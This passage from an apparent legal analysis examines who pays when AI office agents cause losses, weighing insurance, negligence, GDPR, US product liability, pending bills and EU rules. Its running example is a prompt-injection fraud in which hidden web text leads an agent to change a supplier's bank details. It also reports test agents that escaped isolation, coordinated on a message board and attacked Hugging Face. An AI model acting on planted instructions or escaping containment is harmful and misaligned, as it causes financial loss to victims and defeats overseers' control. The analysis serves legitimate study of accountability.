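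The hardest problem is that one default can fail for thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers the 8,000 customers in the example that leave the risky setting on, each with a 2 percent chance per year of losing $50,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects 160 claims a year, or $8 million, and will pay more than $9.5 million in only about one year in a hundred. If instead there is a 2 percent chance each year of a single attack that works against every customer, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $400 million in a year when the attack happens. The average is still $8 million a year, but an insurer that had saved only enough to cover independent losses would go bankrupt after such an attack.

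Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price a mistake by an AI provider that affects many companies. No product in their sample covers such losses across policyholders. They consider shared insurance pools, government support, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds need a measurable trigger, and nobody has agreed on one for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, however, argues that policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

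Some insurers are discussing exclusions for failures of a single AI model or platform that affect many organizations, according to Claims Journal. With such an exclusion, the accounting firm might be covered if a fraudster attacked it alone, but not if the same hidden text worked on every customer of the vendor. The firm should look for exclusions of "systemic" or "widespread" events, and for lower limits on losses that start at a shared provider.

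The vendor can reduce this risk more directly than any insurer. If it loosens a default for 5 percent of those 8,000 customers first and waits for problems, an attack during the trial reaches 400 customers and costs at most $20 million. A staged release would give the insurer a much smaller worst case to price at the start, but it would not help with a flaw that stays hidden until everyone has the new setting.

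## What the deploying organization owes to people outside the contract

The accounting firm's insurer will ask whether the firm owes the client money before paying anything towards the client's loss. The client will almost certainly claim against the firm first, because it has a contract with the firm, whereas a claim against the vendor would have to overcome tort law's limits on duties to strangers and on purely financial loss. A product defect claim might avoid some of these obstacles, but few people would start with one to recover £15,000.

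The supplier in the example has an even simpler claim, because it doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. The firm owed it £40,000, and sending that money to a fraudster does not normally settle the debt.

### Why agency law applies only by analogy

In law, an agent is a person or company authorized to act for someone else, the principal. Contracts the agent makes within that authority bind the principal. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in this sense. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, a summary that US courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a note by the British law firm Bristows, calls the legal status of AI agents a key question at the moment.

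The distinction affects vicarious liability, the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The rule applies only when a person has committed a wrong, and software cannot commit one. The client therefore has to identify a careless person at the firm, perhaps the employee who let the agent open unfamiliar web pages while logged in, or the manager who gave it access to the tax files. If everyone at the firm behaved reasonably, the client has no vicarious liability claim, although the firm might have been liable if a human assistant had made the same mistake.

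### Contracts that software makes

Agents can also commit an organization to a purchase. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no individual reviewed the programs' actions. English courts have recognized automated contracts since at least 1971, when the Court of Appeal held that a car park had made a contract with a driver through its ticket machine.

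In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered whether a cryptocurrency exchange could reverse trades made by a trading company's software. The software had a fallback price for when market data ran out. A fault at the exchange left the order book nearly empty, and the software sold at the fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. The court held that the exchange broke its contract with the trading company by reversing the trades. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the majority looked at what its programmer had known, and found no intention to exploit a mistake.

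That approach fits office agents badly. The trader's own programmer had set the fallback price, whereas an office agent's programmers work for the vendor and have probably never heard of the customer. The majority was also discussing programs that always give the same output for the same input, which language models may not do.

If the accounting firm's agent ordered 500 printer cartridges instead of 50, a seller with no reason to suspect an error could probably hold the firm to the order, whether or not the firm had been careless in leaving approvals off.

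### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Negligence does require carelessness. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known negligence case involving a chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel, as a page linked in the chatbot's answer explained.

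Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

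The decision came from a small claim and does not bind other courts. Air Canada also defended the claim poorly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms it never produced. But Rivers did not need to know who had built the chatbot or chosen its settings, and an outsider suing over an agent would want a court to take the same approach.

The accounting firm's client would base its claim on its contract with the firm, since English law requires a business to provide services with reasonable care and skill. Moffatt relied on something the airline had told them, which is an established basis for recovering a purely financial loss, but the client relied on no statement by the agent.

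### Whether leaving a default unchanged is careless

The client's case then depends on whether a reasonable firm would have changed the setting. The most important facts are what such a firm would have known, what the vendor's documentation warned about, and whether the firm could change the setting.

By late 2026, a firm can hardly argue that nobody knew the danger. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged it by December 2025, and six cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidance in May 2026. A firm that suffered the same fraud in October 2025, the month Atlas launched, could make that argument more credibly.

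Inexperience does little to help a defendant. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. Showing that most other firms also kept the default may not help either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

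Vendor warnings, such as Anthropic's advice to keep Claude's browsers away from financial accounts, also make the client's case against the deploying firm easier. The firm could answer that the vendor's default setting contradicted the warning. That is a good argument against the vendor, but it is weaker against a client who chose neither the agent nor the setting.

Hand's formula also applies to the firm's decision. Suppose that keeping the agent logged out except when necessary costs £250 a year in staff time, and that the default creates a 2 percent chance each year of a client losing £15,000. The expected loss is £300, slightly more than the precaution costs, so the firm is careless if it keeps the default. If one attack would expose ten clients to the same loss, the expected loss is £3,000 and the firm is clearly careless.

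Courts have yet to settle the point for AI agents, so the answers in the table are predictions.

| What the firm faced | Careless towards its client? |
|---|---|
| A clear warning, and a setting an administrator could change in a minute | Probably |
| A clear warning, but only individual employees could change the setting | Probably, if the firm gave them no instructions |
| A default that the vendor loosened after the purchase, without notice | Unclear; a monthly check would have found it, but few small firms make one |
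| A setting that nobody at the firm could change | Not for the setting, but perhaps for giving such an agent access to client files |
| An attack that nobody had foreseen | Probably not |

A court could reasonably find that the firm's inaction was careless towards the client and still let the firm recover money from the vendor, so that the vendor keeps a reason to ship a safe default.

### Data protection law and the tax file

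Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller". By default, a controller may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. The accounting firm is normally the controller of its clients' tax data, while the vendor is usually a "processor" that handles data on the firm's behalf. The law therefore makes the firm responsible for a default that the vendor chose. An agent collecting supplier invoices does not need clients' tax files, so a login that opens both is hard to justify.

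The controller must also keep the data secure and report most breaches to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about them. People who suffer damage from a violation can claim compensation, even if they have never dealt with the firm. This could help the client's employees if the stolen file contained their salaries. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that the controller has to prove its security was adequate, although a successful hack does not by itself prove that the security was poor. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person would have to prove that the security was inadequate.

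A 2022 fine suggests how a regulator might judge an unchanged setting. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined the law firm Tuckers £98,000 after criminals attacked it and published some of its court files. Tuckers had not used multi-factor login for remote access. The ICO accepted that the attackers were mainly to blame, but noted that multi-factor login was cheap and that official guidance already recommended it. An accounting firm that left its agent logged in would face much the same reasoning.

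Processors can be fined as well. In March 2025, the ICO fined Advanced, which supplies software to the health service, £3.07 million after hackers got in through a customer account without multi-factor login. The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires tax preparers to control access to client information and to oversee their service providers.

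The ICO has said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). It said this in October 2026 while questioning OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about agents that had bypassed protections during testing. It has not found any of them in breach. It also opened a call for evidence for a statutory code on agents, so the duties may become more specific.

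### *Mobley v. Workday*

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Derek Mobley sued the vendor directly. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Mobley alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him and other applicants based on race, age and disability.

Mobley's lawyers argued that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers or an indirect employer, as Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* explains. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment agency theory but allowed the agent theory. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent", and an agent can be independently liable if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally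 perform. Mobley had alleged that Workday's customers delegated hiring functions to it, "including rejecting applicants". Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* sets out this reasoning. The alleged agent was Workday itself, so Lin did not have to treat its software as an agent by analogy.

On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective claim for age discrimination, which allowed other applicants to be notified and join, and more than 15,000 have joined. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin mostly refused to dismiss newer claims in June 2026. One of these claims alleges that the software can screen out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps.

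On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age claim and refuse a wider class action. The company describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions [the plaintiffs] challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and recruiters decide whom to reject. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

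Workday's defence is stronger if the features ship switched off. By its count, 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. A vendor that ships its agent in logged-in mode cannot similarly argue that its customers chose the setting.

Still, *Mobley* is of little direct help to the accounting firm's client, because it depends on a statute that extends employers' duties to their agents, and no similar statute covers a badly protected payment system. It also does not excuse the employers, who remain liable for discrimination even if they delegate the hiring.

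### Blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers both vendors and deploying organizations. Other defences remain, including that the defendant did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or shares the fault with someone else. The accounting firm, if sued in California, could still blame the vendor for the default. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 1, 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

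Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, similarly said in September 2026 that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong (PYMNTS, *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*, 2026). *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) sums up the principle in its title. The principle works well when a company tells its agent to do something harmful, but it helps less with the hidden-text fraud, where the harmful instruction came from the fraudster.

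Ferguson has been wary of penalizing toolmakers for what their customers do. In 2024, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC*. But the agency now plans to question executives at leading AI developers about dangers to consumers, according to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Whatever the FTC does, injured people cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves.

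In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it (*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026). Consumer law therefore comes close to imposing the vicarious liability that negligence law lacks. The CMA can fine a business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and may make it compensate consumers. SCL's *When AI Acts* notes that a contract shifting the cost to the vendor does not remove this liability.

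The CMA and ICO also belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), with the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom. On October 30, 2026, the four published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, on how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how they will coordinate their work. The DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers on November 16 about what the regulators expect from companies that bring such agents to market. Both documents concern agents that act for individuals, so they are more relevant to vendors than to a firm using an office agent.

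### The EU AI Act's duties on deployers

Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to deployers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes tools for hiring and for judging creditworthiness. These deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. An agent that collects invoices would not normally be classed as high-risk.

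Under the duty to follow instructions, a deployer that keeps the default settings may break the law if the vendor's instructions recommend logged-out mode but the product ships logged in. A vendor could protect itself with little effort by writing cautious instructions and keeping a convenient default.

A deployer also takes on the provider's heavier duties under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An accounting firm could do the last of these by using its office agent to rank job applicants. It would then have to manage risks and prepare technical documentation for software it did not write. The vendor would normally have to help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

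These duties do not apply yet. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, the new date is August 2, 2028.

### The case against starting with the deploying organization

Many of these rules put the burden on organizations that cannot inspect the agent. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers "will always have far more information than their customers" about how such products work and what can go wrong. It made suppliers responsible for acting on those risks, but still urged customers to check their settings regularly. The CMA was writing about consumers, but a firm with a dozen staff may know little more than they do. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential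 gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models.

Blame can also move down inside the organization. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Management guidance often recommends naming a human owner for each agent, but SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that this owner may be an employee who approved a system they did not design and could not fully inspect. At the accounting firm, that employee could be whoever clicked "approve" on the new bank details.

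These are good reasons to make vendors pay more, but they don't justify leaving the client uncompensated. The firm, unlike the client, chose to use the agent and benefited from the time it saved. Making the firm compensate the client first is fair if the firm can then recover the vendor's share, perhaps under a rule on relative fault like Colorado's. But with a £4,320 cap in its contract, the firm would recover less than a third of the £15,000 even if the vendor were entirely at fault.

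## Suing the vendor in the United States over a risky default

A liability cap limits what the accounting firm can recover from the vendor, but it does not bind the client, who could sue the vendor directly in tort. The firm could also try suing in tort, although many vendors' caps cover tort claims too. In the United States, both claims would depend mainly on state product liability law. Suppose the firm, its client and the vendor are all American, and the losses are $40,000 and $15,000. A claimant would have to show that the agent is a product, that its default or its warnings made it defective, that the defect caused the loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind. American courts have barely begun to answer these questions for AI agents, so lawyers have to reason from cases about tires, school buses and phone apps.

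### Whether an agent is a product

Many state courts take guidance from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the American Law Institute's summary of this area of law. Mukherjee and Chang quote its basic definition of a product, "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". An agent is not tangible, and one that runs on the vendor's computers looks more like a service. But the Restatement also covers other things if people distribute and use them much like tangible goods.

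In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court refused to treat an algorithm as a product. New Jersey used the algorithm to help decide which defendants to release before trial, and the court noted that the algorithm's maker did not distribute it commercially. On that point, an office agent is easier to classify as a product, because vendors sell the same agent to thousands of customers.

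The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let Garcia sue Google as the alleged supplier of a component, a theory that other claimants could use against the developer of the model inside an agent. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided the claims or an appeals court had reviewed the ruling.

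Conway's distinction favors a claimant who sues over a default setting, because logged-in mode is a feature of the software and expresses no idea. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that an AI system can change after release and so may have no fixed design. A default avoids this difficulty because it has a definite value on any given day.

One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) noted in December 2025 that no court had yet decided whether a chatbot's maker was liable for harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, complains that the largest AI companies take advantage of this uncertainty.

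A claimant can avoid the question of whether an AI agent is a product by suing for negligence, which applies to services as well as products. The claimant must then prove that the vendor was careless, and Hand's formula is a common guide to that. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their social media services, although the judge had earlier rejected strict product liability claims in the same group of cases.

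### The safer setting as an alternative design

Under the usual test, set out in Section 2(b) of the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and if leaving out that alternative made the product "not reasonably safe".

Claimants often struggle to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. They may have to pay engineers to describe a safer product that nobody has made, and the manufacturer can answer that it would have cost too much or worked badly. But a claimant who objects to logged-in mode can point to logged-out mode in the same product. The vendor can hardly argue that this alternative was unknown or impossible, because it has already built and sold it. OpenAI, for example, told Atlas users that logged-out mode lowered the risk.

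Whether the safer setting existed before the loss also matters, because Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a claimant from using a later improvement to prove that the original design was defective. If PocketOS sued Railway in federal court over its deleted database, the rule would generally exclude evidence of Railway's later decision to extend its 48-hour undo window to commands from programs, but not evidence that dashboard users already had that window.

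The claimant still has to show that the safer setting was a reasonable default. In the example with 10,000 customers, the case for that default is strong, because starting with the setting off costs the vendor and its customers $0.9m a year and reduces expected losses by $6m. The case is harder to make for an agent sold to answer email, which can do nothing useful while logged out. The claimant would need to propose a narrower alternative, such as access to the mailbox only, and show evidence that the agent could still do its job.

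### The defence that the customer could switch

The vendor may reply that it also offered the safer mode, but the customer used the riskier one. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A reversing school bus hit Concetta Scarangella, a bus driver, in her employer's parking yard. The manufacturer offered an optional alarm that sounded whenever the bus reversed, but her employer had declined it because of the noise.

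The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for leaving out an optional safety device if three conditions hold:

- The buyer knows the product and its uses well, and actually knows that the device is available.
- The product is reasonably safe without the device in some normal uses.
- The buyer is able to weigh the risks and benefits for its own intended use.

A bank whose security team studied logged-out mode and rejected it would probably meet all three. The accounting firm probably wouldn't meet the first, because nobody there had looked at the setting. It also never made a decision about the setting, whereas the bus company chose to decline the alarm. The rule can be harsh on outsiders, though. Scarangella had no say in whether the bus had an alarm, but she still lost her design claim against the manufacturer because her employer had made an informed choice.

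Even if this defence fails, a jury may decide that the firm was partly at fault for never checking the setting. Most states would then reduce the firm's compensation, and some would refuse it altogether if the firm's share of the fault was large enough.

Some states use the older consumer expectations test, either alone or alongside the Restatement's. Under this test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, and the claimant does not need to prove an alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court prefers this test, so it could matter in a case like *Garcia*.

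Few people who ask an agent to collect invoices expect it to change a supplier's bank details. The vendor could argue that prompt injection is so widely publicized that buyers in late 2026 should expect some risk. California's Supreme Court also restricts the consumer-expectations test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience, and the way an agent processes a web page may be too technical. Under California's alternative test, once claimants prove that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would help a claimant who cannot inspect the vendor's software.

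### Warnings

A product can also be defective because its warnings were inadequate. Vendors of AI agents have published many warnings, so the dispute may be about where they appear. Few employees read help pages, but a notice shown when the agent first opens a payment system reaches the person about to take the risk.

The claimant must also show that a better warning would have prevented the loss. Many states presume that people follow adequate warnings, but a vendor could rebut this with logs of an employee clicking past similar notices.

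A clear warning does not necessarily excuse an unsafe design. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim, and the tire exploded. A prominent label warned against this, but the Texas Supreme Court still upheld the finding of a design defect because a safer design was available and competitors already used it. A vendor that tells customers to use its agent logged out but ships it logged in has the same problem. The warning may help the claimant by showing that the vendor foresaw the danger.

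Under the Restatement, a seller may also have to warn existing customers about a serious danger that it discovers after the sale, if it can identify and reach them. An agent vendor can put a notice on every customer's screen the same day, whereas a carmaker may struggle to find people who bought its cars second-hand. If the vendor learned that a particular prompt injection was emptying customers' accounts and told nobody for a month, customers attacked later in that month would have a strong claim that it failed to warn them.

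### Purely financial losses

The economic loss rule may defeat the claim even if the agent is clearly defective. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), defective turbines on oil tankers damaged only themselves, and the companies that had chartered the ships sued the manufacturer for repair costs and lost income. The US Supreme Court rejected their tort claims, reasoning that commercial buyers can negotiate warranties or buy insurance, and that without a limit manufacturers could face claims of indefinite size. *East River* was a maritime case, but most states apply a similar rule to products on land.

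The rule would probably block the accounting firm's claim for $40,000 because the firm had a contract with the vendor, lost only money, and could in theory have negotiated a better warranty. The firm would then have only its rights under the contract, subject to any disclaimer of warranties.

Claimants can recover for damage to property other than the defective product. If an agent controlling a warehouse robot wrecked $40,000 of stock, the stock's owner would have a much better claim than the accounting firm, which lost the same amount. It's less certain whether erased data counts as property. PocketOS would have needed to argue that it does if Railway had not recovered the database.

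The client has a stronger case for an exception, because it had no chance to negotiate with the vendor. Courts have divided over a similar problem, in which hackers steal payment card details from a company and banks that have no contract with it bear the costs. In *Sovereign Bank v. BJ's Wholesale Club* (2008), a federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law rejected a bank's negligence claim. In *Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland Payment Systems* (2013), another appeals court, applying New Jersey law, let the banks' claim continue. It reasoned that Heartland, which processed card payments, could foresee which banks a breach would harm, and that the banks might otherwise have no remedy.

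The client could argue that the vendor of an office agent likewise foresees harm to its customers' clients. But *Heartland* involved a defined group of banks, while an agent vendor's customers may have millions of clients, and courts worry about liability on that scale. The *Heartland* reasoning is still fairer to the client, since the main justification for the economic loss rule is that the injured party could have protected itself by contract.

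Legal costs could still exceed the client's $15,000, but a shared default makes a class action more practical because all class members can challenge the same vendor decision. Customers may have agreed to individual arbitration in the vendor's terms, but outsiders have not.

### The attacker's part in the loss

The vendor can also argue that the fraudster caused the loss. A criminal's deliberate act sometimes breaks the legal connection between a defect and the harm. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), for example, a federal appeals court rejected claims against companies whose ordinary fertilizer products terrorists had turned into an explosive for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

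A crime does not usually break the causal link between a design and the resulting loss if the risk of that crime is what made the design unsafe. For example, a maker of locks that open with a hairpin cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. Prompt injection is one of the main reasons to offer logged-out mode, so a vendor would struggle to argue that the hidden-text fraud was unforeseeable. The vendor would have a stronger argument that the firm should have phoned the supplier, but this would probably reduce the vendor's share of the loss rather than eliminate it.

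Because the fraudster wrote the hidden text, the vendor might also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims over content that other people supply. But in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court refused to apply Section 230 to a claim about an app's own design, and a claim about a default setting is similar.

### Bills in Congress

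Congress has taken more interest in liability since July 21, 2026, when OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack and about 700 carried it out. AI companies later disclosed that their models had also hacked government websites and other companies.

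These incidents differ from a loss caused by a default because no customer had deployed the agents. The resulting proposals therefore focus on hacking and on developers. The table compares four bills and drafts, two of which predate the attack. It uses the text of the first, the *AI LEAD Act* (Durbin and Hawley, 2025). For the others, it uses Stanciuc, the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), and NBC News Clone, an unofficial copy of an NBC News report.

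| Proposal | Sponsors | When the developer would be liable | Position of the deploying organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) | Careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Liable if it substantially modifies the system, intentionally misuses it, or has to stand in for a developer that cannot pay |
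| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy (Democrat) | It lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Its AI caused harm, even if it took reasonable care | The draft concentrates on developers |
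| Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act | Senator Cynthia Lummis (Republican) | Protected from many civil claims if it makes the required disclosures | Professionals remain responsible for the advice they give |

The AI LEAD Act would help the accounting firm's client most. It treats AI systems as products and uses a design test very close to section 2(b). It also counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, so the economic loss rule would largely cease to apply in these cases. A developer could not use its contracts to limit liability unreasonably, so a cap of 12 months' fees might be unenforceable. The bill defines "developer" to include anyone who designs or produces the system, which would normally cover the agent's vendor as well as the company that trained the model.

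Deploying organizations would face little risk of liability under the bill for changing a setting. The bill defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters what the product is for or how it works. A vendor that supplies a switch for logged-in mode clearly anticipates that customers will use it, so even a customer that turned the mode on against the vendor's advice would probably not be liable under this part of the bill. That customer would have less reason to be careful than it should have under Shavell's analysis, although its own clients could still sue it under state law.

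The bill's definition of a claimant includes companies, but its enforcement section allows only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general to sue. An individual client could therefore claim the $15,000, but a firm that is a company apparently could not claim its own $40,000.

Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists the bill's supporters, including several child-safety groups and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. Trial lawyers would benefit from more lawsuits, but the bill also draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's analysis. The Drug and Device Law Blog criticizes the bill for treating harm by chatbots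 as established before any court has determined liability.

The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. That law already lets some victims sue, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. The bill would help a company whose systems an agent had broken into. It fits the accounting firm's fraud less well, since the agent used the firm's own login rather than breaking in. Reports differ on whether the bill has been introduced. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported on October 2 that Hawley and Murphy had announced plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described it as already introduced.

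Trahan released the draft CLAIM Act on October 7. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Under strict liability, the client would not have to argue about how carefully the vendor had tested its agent. But unless the final text covers purely financial harm, the economic loss rule could still defeat the claim.

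Lummis's 2025 bill would shift liability in the opposite direction. It covers professionals who use AI in their work, such as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers. If accountants also qualify, a developer that disclosed the danger of prompt injection could gain protection, leaving the accounting firm to answer to its client. Disclosure helps a professional who can act on it, but it helps much less when the product's default setting exposes the customer to the disclosed danger anyway.

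*Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a bill in September that would set security standards for AI agents. The AI LEAD Act would treat a product that broke an applicable safety law as defective for the risks that law addresses. If both bills passed and the standards covered login settings, a claimant could prove a defect just by showing that the vendor had not followed the standards.

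### The administration's case for existing law

Eastland reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, shares Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. On October 9, the Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm" or face unspecified consequences.

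There is a fair argument for relying on courts, because judges can decide whether a particular default was reasonable without Congress having to define every setting. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee that the common law was "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But Ohm did not think existing law was sufficient, and asked Congress to impose strict liability on AI developers. By LaCasse's account, his proposal also covered deployers and concerned serious physical injuries and deaths, so it would not help people who had only lost money.

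Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is more doubtful, and according to Stanciuc has warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Intent is less of an obstacle in a civil suit over a risky default, because people at the vendor chose the default and the claimant does not have to prove that they meant harm. The economic loss rule is the more serious weakness in the administration's position. Someone whom an agent physically injures has a plausible claim against the vendor under existing law, but in many states someone who loses only money has little recourse.

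A federal law could also weaken the state law the administration relies on. In September, senators were discussing a duty of care that would require AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would also override state AI laws. If the final wording covered ordinary tort claims, it could replace the client's best way to sue the vendor with a federal official's judgment. An earlier discussion draft, from March, would have put a duty of care on deployers as well as developers. That draft would have let states keep stronger protections, according to a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

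None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and Durbin and Lummis both leave the Senate then. Democrats won control of both chambers in November's elections and are preparing new bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could veto any that pass.

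## The European Union's product liability rules

American courts are still working out whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability directive, includes software in its definition of a product in Article 4(1). According to its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law, software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. An agent that customers reach only through a website is therefore a product under this directive, though often not under the Cyber Resilience Act.

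Liability is strict, but the directive compensates only a short list of losses, and stolen money is not on it.

### When and where the rules apply

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by December 9, 2026. The new rules cover products that reach the market on or after that date, and the 1985 rules continue to cover products that reached it earlier. The original text said "after 9 December", so a product launched on December 9 would have fallen under neither set of rules. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

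Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's overview from late summer, sorts the states into four groups:

| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
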